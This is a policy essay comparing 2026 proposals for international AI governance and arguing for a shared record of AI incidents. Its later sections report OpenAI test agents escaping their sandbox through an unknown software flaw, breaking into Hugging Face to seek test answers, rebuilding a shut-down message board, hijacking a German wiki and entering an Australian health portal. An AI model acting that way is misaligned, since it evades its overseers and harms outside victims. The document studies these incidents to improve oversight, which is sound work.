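Two European leaders have made plans that do not depend on American leadership. Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants in Paris and by video on 9 November. The leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan, Sierra Leone and four other countries took part, as did the US treasury secretary, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its supporters to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

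ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) has the fullest account of the commitments. Developers promise to publish what they know of their models' abilities, limits and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to build in a way to shut them down. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Together they will develop a common way to evaluate models, building on the existing network of AI safety institutes, and put the non-sensitive results in a public repository. They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for cooperation on incidents.

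Macron wrote that he had "secured commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

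Macron's idea of making companies accept the principles before they enter a market would provide a way to enforce them. ABC Color does not list it among the commitments, so it remains his own proposal. It would require each participating government to turn the principles into law, and the EU to fit them into its AI Act. Many of the promises are also too vague for a customs officer or a court to apply. "Facilitate evaluation" could mean giving evaluators a week with a finished product or months of access to the model's inner workings.

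Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to finish an AI agreement, the "Manchester Compact", at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He told a committee of MPs on 30 November this year that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it might develop itself with little human involvement. The compact would have four guardrails. Three would require that people can intervene when AI goes wrong, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, and that independent experts check developers' work. Accounts of the fourth differ. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes it as safeguards against misuse, while IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* describes it as public benefit, for example in medicine.

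Other governments have not yet agreed to any of this. Britain's AI Security Institute is to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which gives Burnham something more specific to negotiate over than a list of principles. He has called Britain an "honest broker" because of its ties with the EU, the US and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The G20's main attraction is that the US and China are already members. But it works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force, so either country could weaken the compact before signing it and ignore it afterwards.

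### The five plans compared

| Plan | Who decides | Who pays | Who must comply | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Governments, advised by independent experts, with the US leading | Unsettled | Countries and companies that want access to the technology | China is a member in the May version; in July Altman asks only that participants follow the rules |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | A board with independent experts, under US federal oversight | Mostly industry | Nobody at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Must pass the tests to enter the US market |
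| Amodei's agency and coalition | The US government at home; each member state in the coalition | Unsettled | Developers above a threshold of computing power | The coalition denies them chips while China stays outside |
| Macron's Paris Call | Each signatory for itself | Unsettled | Nobody by law; Macron wants to make acceptance a condition of market access | Free to sign; market access would be the only pressure |
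| Burnham's Manchester Compact | G20 leaders, by consensus | Britain funds the institute drafting the standards; the rest is unsettled | Nobody, unless governments pass laws | China has a seat in the G20 |

Of the five, only Hassabis says where the money would come from. Only his plan and Amodei's would give anyone the power to stop a release, and both would place that power in the US.

### States without a vote

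A country outside the group could suffer from a model it had no part in approving. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan gives African governments no say over which models their people could use.

Supporters can reply that these countries have no vote now. An American company decides when to release a model, and the US government can cut off foreign users, as it did in June. A published test would be an improvement on that. Some of the protection would also reach everyone. If a test stops the release of a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, people in Nairobi are safer, as are people in California.

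This reply works for dangers that are the same everywhere but badly for dangers that vary by place. A model that gives the wrong drug doses in Hausa could pass all four of Amodei's tests, and a board of Americans would have little reason to look for the problem.

Another reply is that outsiders can join. Sierra Leone took part in Macron's meeting, the Paris Call is open to new signatories, and Amodei hopes that his coalition will eventually include the whole world. But he would admit countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards", which the founders would have written. The Financial Action Task Force has worked this way for decades, since far more countries follow its standards than belong to it. Amodei's plan would be harsher on latecomers, because a poor country that could not yet meet the standards would lose access to the chips while still bearing the risk from AI.

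A small group could give countries outside it some protection without giving them a vote. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposes bringing civil society into the writing of standards. Civil society groups from countries without a seat could take part. Liability rules could also protect outsiders. If the Paris signatories settle who pays for harm abroad, a hospital in Ghana might be able to sue the developer whose model shut it down, though it would still have to prove that the model caused the shutdown and find a court that would hear the case.

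The objection is a good reason for a small group not to call its rules global standards, but it doesn't justify delaying testing. Outsiders would be no safer if the US released its models untested while 193 states negotiated.

### Developers the group cannot reach

Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country. TechCentral notes that he does not explain how a US-based body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu take the tests. If refusing the tests meant losing access to the US market, an American developer would lose its home customers, but a Chinese developer with mostly Chinese customers would lose much less.

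Open models are even harder to control. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access, and the company released its latest model for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. US law could forbid American cloud companies to host an untested model, and most would probably obey. That would keep the model out of American products, but it would not protect an American hospital from a hacker abroad who had downloaded a copy.

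Hassabis hopes that the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab" will attract developers. This might appeal to a Chinese company that wanted foreign business customers. But the company would have to hand its best model to a body that works with the US national laboratories, and Beijing would probably forbid that.

Amodei's answer does not need China's consent. Denying China chips limits what its developers can build, and he credits existing controls with much of the American lead. But Beijing would then have even less reason to accept checks on its laboratories from the coalition withholding the chips.

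Burnham's compact and the idea OpenAI put forward in May would instead give China a seat, which seems the most likely way to get Beijing to order its own companies to comply. But China may not want a junior seat in a US-led body. It has founded its own organisation in Shanghai, and Tanner and colleagues conclude that China has ambitions to build an alternative structure for governing AI. The G20 would be easier for China to accept because its presidency rotates, but any rules would then need approval from both Beijing and Washington.

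A body that bound only American developers would still be useful while they were ahead. It would see each dangerous ability first and could warn hospitals and software makers before a Chinese model had it. A slowdown, however, would use up the lead. If Chinese laboratories were six months behind and kept working, a six-month pause would let them draw level, and American companies would then press to start again. Hassabis's body could therefore keep testing models indefinitely, but unless China slowed down too, it could hold them back only for about as long as the American lead lasted.

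## The case against any international body

Opponents of an international body think national laws, voluntary commitments by companies and narrow deals between governments are enough to manage AI, or at least the most that can work. The US government is the most powerful of these opponents, and its reasons are partly self-interested, but other governments could make most of the same arguments.

### The US position

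Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, set out the administration's case in full at a summit in New Delhi in February, in a speech the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. He argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local", and that international efforts are either "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

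Kratsios also thinks a focus on speculative risks protects the largest companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He offered nuclear power as a warning, since the world left much of its promise unrealised for decades. He wants existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, with a medicines agency, for example, covering AI in medicine. Other countries would buy American chips and models and run them under their own laws. This arrangement suits American sales, and he was promoting a US export programme in the same speech.

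His choice between symbolism and sacrifice leaves out bodies like the Financial Action Task Force, which cannot command any state but still changes what banks do.

He repeated the argument at the UN Security Council on 23 September. France convened the meeting, the Security Council's first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Outside speakers made fairly modest requests, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises. Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for warning governments about new threats. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that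 every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Kratsios replied that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Nobody had explicitly asked for a regulator, but he also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency gives some support to the worry that a modest body may gain power over time, since the agency received its stronger verification powers forty years after its founding.

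He did say the UN should share "best practices to build domestic capacity", according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

The US has taken the same position to the G20. On 1 September a White House official said that Washington would use talks before the December leaders' summit in Miami to press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, notes that the G20 cannot create a regulator, but that governments cite its language when they act at home. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety.

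Ministers at that week's G20 meeting in North Carolina also produced the Carolina Principles, which both the US and China signed. The principles ask countries to apply existing sector rules to new technology and to write new laws only for "novel considerations", according to the news site Domino Theory. China was founding an international body in Shanghai at the time, so its signature does not mean it opposes such bodies. The US also endorsed the non-binding declaration from the New Delhi summit, a sign, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures.

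### What the companies signed

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their abilities and behaviour, including any ability to help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor should assess it, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

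The accord's monitoring applies "during training and deployment", and companies should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord therefore covers accidents during testing, which the EU's AI Act exempts. The companies agreed to it within three months of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, much faster than states could have negotiated a treaty.

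But the accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to tell the public or a foreign victim what went wrong. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies grading only their own.

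The White House added dates after a meeting on 3 December, saying the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Board committees "will aim to" meet by the same January date to review compliance. So there is little evidence yet about how well the accord works.

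Supporters of voluntary action can cite one encouraging case. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the day before the signing, OpenAI said it was holding back a model called Astra 6.1 because it had failed the company's internal safety tests. No regulator ordered this. The case shows that a developer will sometimes delay a product at its own expense, though it is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if a rival were about to release something better.

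Amodei signed the accord but said afterwards that the mechanism for addressing the risks "is still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### Voters and speed

Americans can vote out members of Congress who pass a bad AI law, but not the staff of an international agency. Governments that hold no free elections would also help choose the agency's rules. Kratsios told the Security Council that the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans and added, "You should do the same for your people."

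This is a good argument about how people use AI, because each country can decide whether it wants AI in its schools or courts, but it is weaker for how companies build and test models. Kratsios boasted in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms log on from outside the US. Those people can vote for a government that restricts the finished product, but they have no vote on the US laws that govern how it is built and tested.

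The argument also depends on legislators passing laws. Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary, and Trump has argued that the US needs no new AI-specific regulation. In late 2025 he issued an order that tried to stop states from contradicting a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Opponents of a global regulator can still support a strong national one, and that position makes a better case than the administration's.

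One argument is that diplomacy is too slow to keep up with AI. The UN designed many of its procedures in the era of telegrams, according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*. Four years ago only five delegations mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches, compared with 128 of 194 this September. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, says the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

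National governments can act within days. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June. Three days later, the US government restricted foreign access to it, and the company withdrew it from the public. A body of 193 states, or even 20, would be unlikely to agree on such an order that quickly. But a fast decision can be a poor one. The US later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the episode a debacle.

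Slowness is therefore a strong objection to a body that would decide whether a particular model may go on sale, or that would write technical limits into a treaty. It is a much weaker objection to a shared definition of an incident, which could stay the same for years. National legislatures can also be slow.

### Rivals and the largest firms

The risk that test results will leak favours a small group over a universal one, and it also counts against any body that includes a rival. Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown software flaws. The company decided not to release the model publicly and shared it with a group that has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. No Chinese institution belongs to the group, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A body with China as a member could not deny it access so easily.

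Opponents also fear that a rival could use the body to slow the leader down. A pause erodes the leader's advantage, so a follower has reason to vote for one whatever it thinks about safety. Trump told the General Assembly that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". If he meant it, Washington would lose from a shared truce, and proof that China had paused would not lead it to do the same. But the speech may not reflect US strategy, and his later talk of joint guardrails with Xi Jinping points the other way.

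Almost all of China's models are open for anyone to download, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its competitiveness. So each side could suspect the other of using the same safety rule to gain an advantage.

The fear of spying applies mainly to audits. A body that only judged states' laws and regulators, as Robert Trager proposes, would have far fewer secrets to leak, though it would learn more if it collected data from computing companies.

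Kratsios's claim that safety rules entrench incumbents rests on compliance costs that do not shrink with the size of the company. He said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure this year. If an international licence cost $10 million in tests and paperwork, the four would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank would spend half its money before it had sold anything. This gives some reason to suspect the motives of the heads of the largest companies, who keep asking for standards.

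An international body could exempt small developers, and both Amodei's and Hassabis's plans apply only above a threshold. The objection also counts against the White House accord, under which six of the industry's richest companies meet regularly to write its standards and no start-up has a seat.

Uniform rules also carry the risk that if a rule is mistaken, people may have no alternative in another country. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave an example at the Security Council, though he did not draw this conclusion. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it relied on a Chinese model to help defend itself because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Had every country imposed the American restrictions, the defenders would have lost a useful tool. However, attackers can download an unrestricted model too.

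### Technical talks instead of a treaty

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, reach a similar conclusion without the hostility to international cooperation. They want American and Chinese experts to meet regularly and compare how they test for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. The talks would leave out export controls and not press China to give up open models.

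Opponents of an international body can point to a precedent for states accepting limits without a bargain. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each had its own reasons for the policy. Opponents can also point to the US-China talks on AI in Geneva that year. The US sent mostly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion wandered into politics and trade. If two countries could not keep to the subject, a meeting of 193 probably would not either.

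Opponents of an international body object to treating AI talks as arms control, and the physical differences between AI and nuclear weapons help to explain why arms control is a poor model. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the total with a state's records. A trained model is a file, so a developer can copy it without leaving a gap in any stockpile, and users can alter an open model without its developer knowing. The comparison works better before training ends, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of scarce chips, which inspectors could count. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would therefore have more to inspect in data centres than in finished models.

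Talks without bargaining can spread any measure that each side would want anyway. Washington and Beijing each have their own reasons to stop terrorists from using their countries' models to make a virus. But a government that would slow down only if its rival did needs a commitment from the rival, and MacCarthy and Schonander deliberately leave commitments out. They would consider "red lines" later, once the two sides had built some trust. They also accept that the talks could grow into a global forum, provided it stayed "rigidly non-regulatory".

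### A country harmed from abroad

The hardest case for opponents is a country harmed by a model built abroad, as Australia was this year. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance programme. OpenAI has said it learned of this only in August. According to AP's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, the company told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, by writing to a department's generic email address. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

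Opponents can answer that Australia is handling this through its own laws. By 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. He promised mandatory reporting of breaches and a regulator that could evaluate models and enforce significant penalties, with legislation due in parliament next year. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify victims, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

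Opponents can add that a council would not have prevented the harm. Australia's security agencies missed the intrusion, and OpenAI could not have reported it during the weeks when it had not noticed it either. A duty to report could have shortened only the delay between August and 10 September, and a national law can impose that duty. The agent had broken no Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare hack*, and only Australia's parliament can change that.

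This is a good answer for Australia, although its government evidently considers it incomplete, since it also signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. The new regulator is supposed to oversee security while companies develop their models, but OpenAI develops its models mostly in the US. Australia can make inspection a condition of doing business there, and OpenAI may well accept because Australia is a rich market.

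Malawi could not get the same terms. If an agent broke into its health ministry, the government might never find out, and the developer would lose very little if Malawi banned its products. Opponents could reply that the developer's home country should protect foreigners. Congress could require American companies to notify victims abroad and let them sue in American courts, without any new institution. But Malawians would then depend on a legislature they do not elect, which is what Kratsios finds unacceptable for Americans.

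Malawi could also seek a bilateral deal, as China did in September with its narrow arrangement with the US on AI incidents. But Malawi would have to ask for a favour, because it lacks the powerful laboratories that give the US a reason to bargain with China.

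## A shared record of AI incidents

If an AI agent broke into Malawi's health ministry, neither a court nor a council could help until somebody noticed the break-in and told the ministry. A shared incident record would get such news to the people who need it. It would also let developers learn from accidents at other companies, which they now hear about mostly from the press.

### From event to warning

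In a working system, people who noticed an incident would report it to a national agency, which would check the report and forward it to the council. Council staff would match it with other reports of the same event, look for a cause, and warn anyone else who could be harmed in the same way. Each step needs a rule, and most of these rules are harder to write than they look.

Developers are the obvious ones to require reports from, because they hold the logs, but outsiders may discover an incident first. This spring OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there in two months, passing messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Independent researchers also reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May,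 according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A council would therefore have to accept reports from victims and researchers too, and be able to require developers to respond to them.

People disagree even more about what to count. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* notes that some existing definitions cover only proven harm, while others include near misses. Some exclude deliberate misuse, such as fraud with faked video, because the system worked as intended, and some exclude slow damage that no single event causes. The Future Society recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. That would limit the paperwork, but this year's most notorious incident began with a near miss, which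 OpenAI could have chosen not to report under a voluntary system.

A short deadline gets a warning out quickly but produces a thin report, because nobody understands the accident yet. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests something similar for AI, with a bare notice first and the details after the company has brought the problem under control.

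The OECD's common reporting format, published in 2025, has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory fields may be enough to count incidents, but they are hardly enough to learn from one. Arnold and Llerena list what an investigator would want to know about an escape like OpenAI's: how hard the test environment was to leave, which safeguards the researchers had switched off, what they had told the models to do, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before.

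Few people should see a full incident report, because it may describe a flaw that can still be exploited. The council could limit the full report to a small cleared staff, send regulators a version without the secrets, and publish a summary. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. But some American state laws restrict what a state can pass on about a company's internal use of its models, so an office in Illinois could receive a report and be unable to share it.

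Without inspectors, the council would check reports mainly by comparing them, since the developer knows which model acted and the victim knows what it lost. In its July statement on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* reports that OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Both accounts may be partly true, if OpenAI saw something odd but did not connect it with Hugging Face. A council that held both companies' logs could find out whether that happened.

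Warnings should go first to whoever can fix the problem. In computer security, a researcher tells a software maker about a flaw privately, and the public learns of it after the repair. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, advises governments to start with AI security incidents because such routines already exist and companies resist them less. The record would then initially cover break-ins but miss other harms, such as a chatbot harming a vulnerable teenager.

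Countries also need teams that can act on warnings. Low-income countries have only six incident response teams between them, according to a World Development Report 2026 figure cited in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have no team. Richer countries are often unprepared too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A council that paid only for a database would mostly help countries that already have response teams.

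### What the press finds and what the law requires

The largest public collections of AI incidents rely on journalists. Editors of the AI Incident Database group news reports by event. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, though the rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more press interest. The OECD's incident monitor collects news stories and summarises them with AI. Neither needs a company's permission to record an incident, and both can include misuse that reporting laws don't cover.

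However, the monitor is a poor tool for counting incidents. Between 21 July and 19 August it created at least five entries for the Hugging Face break-in and its aftermath. The earliest, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), mentions one victim. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four other platforms, while OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), published the same day, adds only a customer account at one computing company. Press collections also omit incidents that journalists never hear about, including almost every near miss inside a laboratory.

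Compulsory reports can reach inside the laboratory, but only as far as the legal definition goes.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
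| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours |
| EU and UK data protection law | The organisation that controls the data | A breach of personal data | 72 hours after learning of it, where feasible |
| EU, NIS2 | Organisations the law covers, such as operators of essential services | A significant cybersecurity incident | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month |

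Illinois has adopted the same definition as California and New York, also from January. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm. The highest threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the government would be unlikely to need a report to learn of harm on that scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The report needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

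The European definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, has fewer conditions but leaves many of its terms vague. Harm that builds up gradually is another problem. Tech Policy Press describes an attacker who, in 2025, split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and had Anthropic's model carry them out. Under the EU's draft guidance for high-risk systems, no single task would clearly have been reportable.

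Companies have a strong reason not to report more than the law requires. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) identifies product liability as the main obstacle. In March a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. A company that keeps a frank written record of the harm its AI has done may have to give it to opposing lawyers. The European Commission's template for AI incident reports states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That helps a little, but a claimant would want the facts in the report more than an admission.

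### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and put the models in an environment cut off from the internet, except for one tool for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that tool, got out, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that the answers to the test might be there. Fortune (2026) reports that the models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

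| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents under test reach the internet | A team inside OpenAI |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which contains the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who did it | The public; Hugging Face had already told law enforcement |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own | The public; OpenAI had also told the maker of the flawed tool |
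| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that agents used accounts on four other services | The public; OpenAI was notifying the services' owners |
| Late August | OpenAI publishes a fuller report, including the warning signs from May | The public |

OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act exempts testing before release and limits its reporting duty to models already on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the duty. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that later incidents may not be. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and that nobody knows how this applies to a model that accidentally escapes into the real world. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the American state laws cover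 the break-in, because it caused limited financial loss and no injury.

OpenAI seems to have been less forthcoming about smaller incidents. Euractiv reports that it filed no formal EU report on either the RubyGems or the German wiki incident. But TNW reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed a filing about the wiki and would not say when it arrived. A public register of reports, even one that listed only dates, would settle whether and when OpenAI filed.

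If every rule in the first table had applied, regulators would have received a confusing set of reports. If Hugging Face learned of the attack on 13 July and Europeans' personal data was involved, it would have had to report to a data protection authority by 16 July, describing data taken by an unknown attacker. If NIS2 covered the company, it would also have owed another agency an early warning by 14 July and a fuller one by 16 July. If OpenAI's reporting deadlines ran from 16 July, it would have had to report by 19 July under New York's rule, had it been in force, by 21 July under the European code and by 31 July under California's rule. Its reports would have described a model and the steps taken to control it. An official with only one company's report might not have realised that both companies were reporting the same event. A council could fix this cheaply by giving each event one number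 and requiring every report to include a few shared fields, such as the time, the victim and the model.

Extending the laws to near misses would have been the more valuable change. On 26 May the agents' escape had apparently hurt nobody, so none of the laws clearly made it reportable. If they had, the New York deadline would have been 29 May and the Californian one 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face began. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that agents also began finding Hugging Face credentials around that time. OpenAI believes this was unrelated to the later breach, but Hugging Face could have checked its systems and changed its passwords if it had been told.

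However, OpenAI already knew about the escape in May, and the attack still happened in July. According to Küsters, the company found and shut down a message board that its agents had set up to share methods, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. So a report to a regulator would have helped only if the regulator had pressed OpenAI to do more, or if the report had reached someone else in danger.

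A council might have seen a pattern that no single regulator could. Within about four months, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki, allegedly targeted an American software registry, entered an Australian health portal and broke into Hugging Face. Any one of these incidents could look like a curiosity, but reports of the first three, all about the same developer, would have been grounds for a warning by late June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI learned of the Australian break-in only in August, so the council would have seen the pattern in time only if the victims had noticed the incidents and known where to report them.

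Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, so a good American reporting law could have connected them without any international body. The case for a council depends on the other victims, and on laboratories abroad that could have checked whether their own agents had a similar way out.

### Lessons from aircraft, reactors and epidemics

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misread an unclear instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

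The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names. The regulator generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though crimes and accidents are excluded. Investigators handle accidents, and under Annex 13 of the aviation treaty their sole objective is to prevent future ones. Courts can still decide separately who should pay.

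McGregor wants the same blameless culture for AI. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot who reports is protecting a licence, while an AI company may be protecting itself from a very large lawsuit. Complete confidentiality would also let a company hide harm from the person it had harmed. Aviation's distinction between near misses and accidents offers a reasonable compromise. Developers could report near misses in confidence but would have to tell any outside victim promptly and by name.

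Nuclear regulators have shared reports on reactor incidents since the early 1980s through a system that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run jointly. Participation is voluntary. Regulators and other approved users can read the full reports, and summaries are published for everyone else. The system works fairly well for learning from mishaps, because every regulator wants to know which parts fail, but it did not ensure prompt warning of the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union told other countries nothing for two days, until monitors at a Swedish power plant more than 1,000 kilometres away detected the radiation. Within five months, states had adopted a convention requiring early notification of accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

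Agents that escape can also leave traces abroad, but a hospital's computers have no equivalent of a radiation alarm. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations deal with this better than the nuclear rules do. They let the organization ask a government to confirm unofficial information, such as a press report, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. A council with that power could have asked the US government about the German wiki as soon as researchers found it.

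The health regulations also define a reportable event better than the AI laws do. A government must report an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Under an AI version of this test, OpenAI's May escape would have been reportable before anyone was hurt, because it was unusual and other laboratories might well have been vulnerable to something similar.

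South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021. The WHO declared it a variant of concern two days later, and laboratories everywhere could start testing vaccines against it. But Britain and other countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days, so South Africa suffered for reporting it. A council could easily repeat this mistake. If the body in Robert Trager's plan, whose members would restrict trade with badly regulated countries, also kept the incident record, every report could become evidence against the state that sent it. American aviation avoids this problem because NASA collects the reports while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. A council would need a similar separation.

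### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The one new arrangement between governments for reporting AI incidents is bilateral and very short. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States published nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American version uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese version uses "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, adds that the leaders also agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

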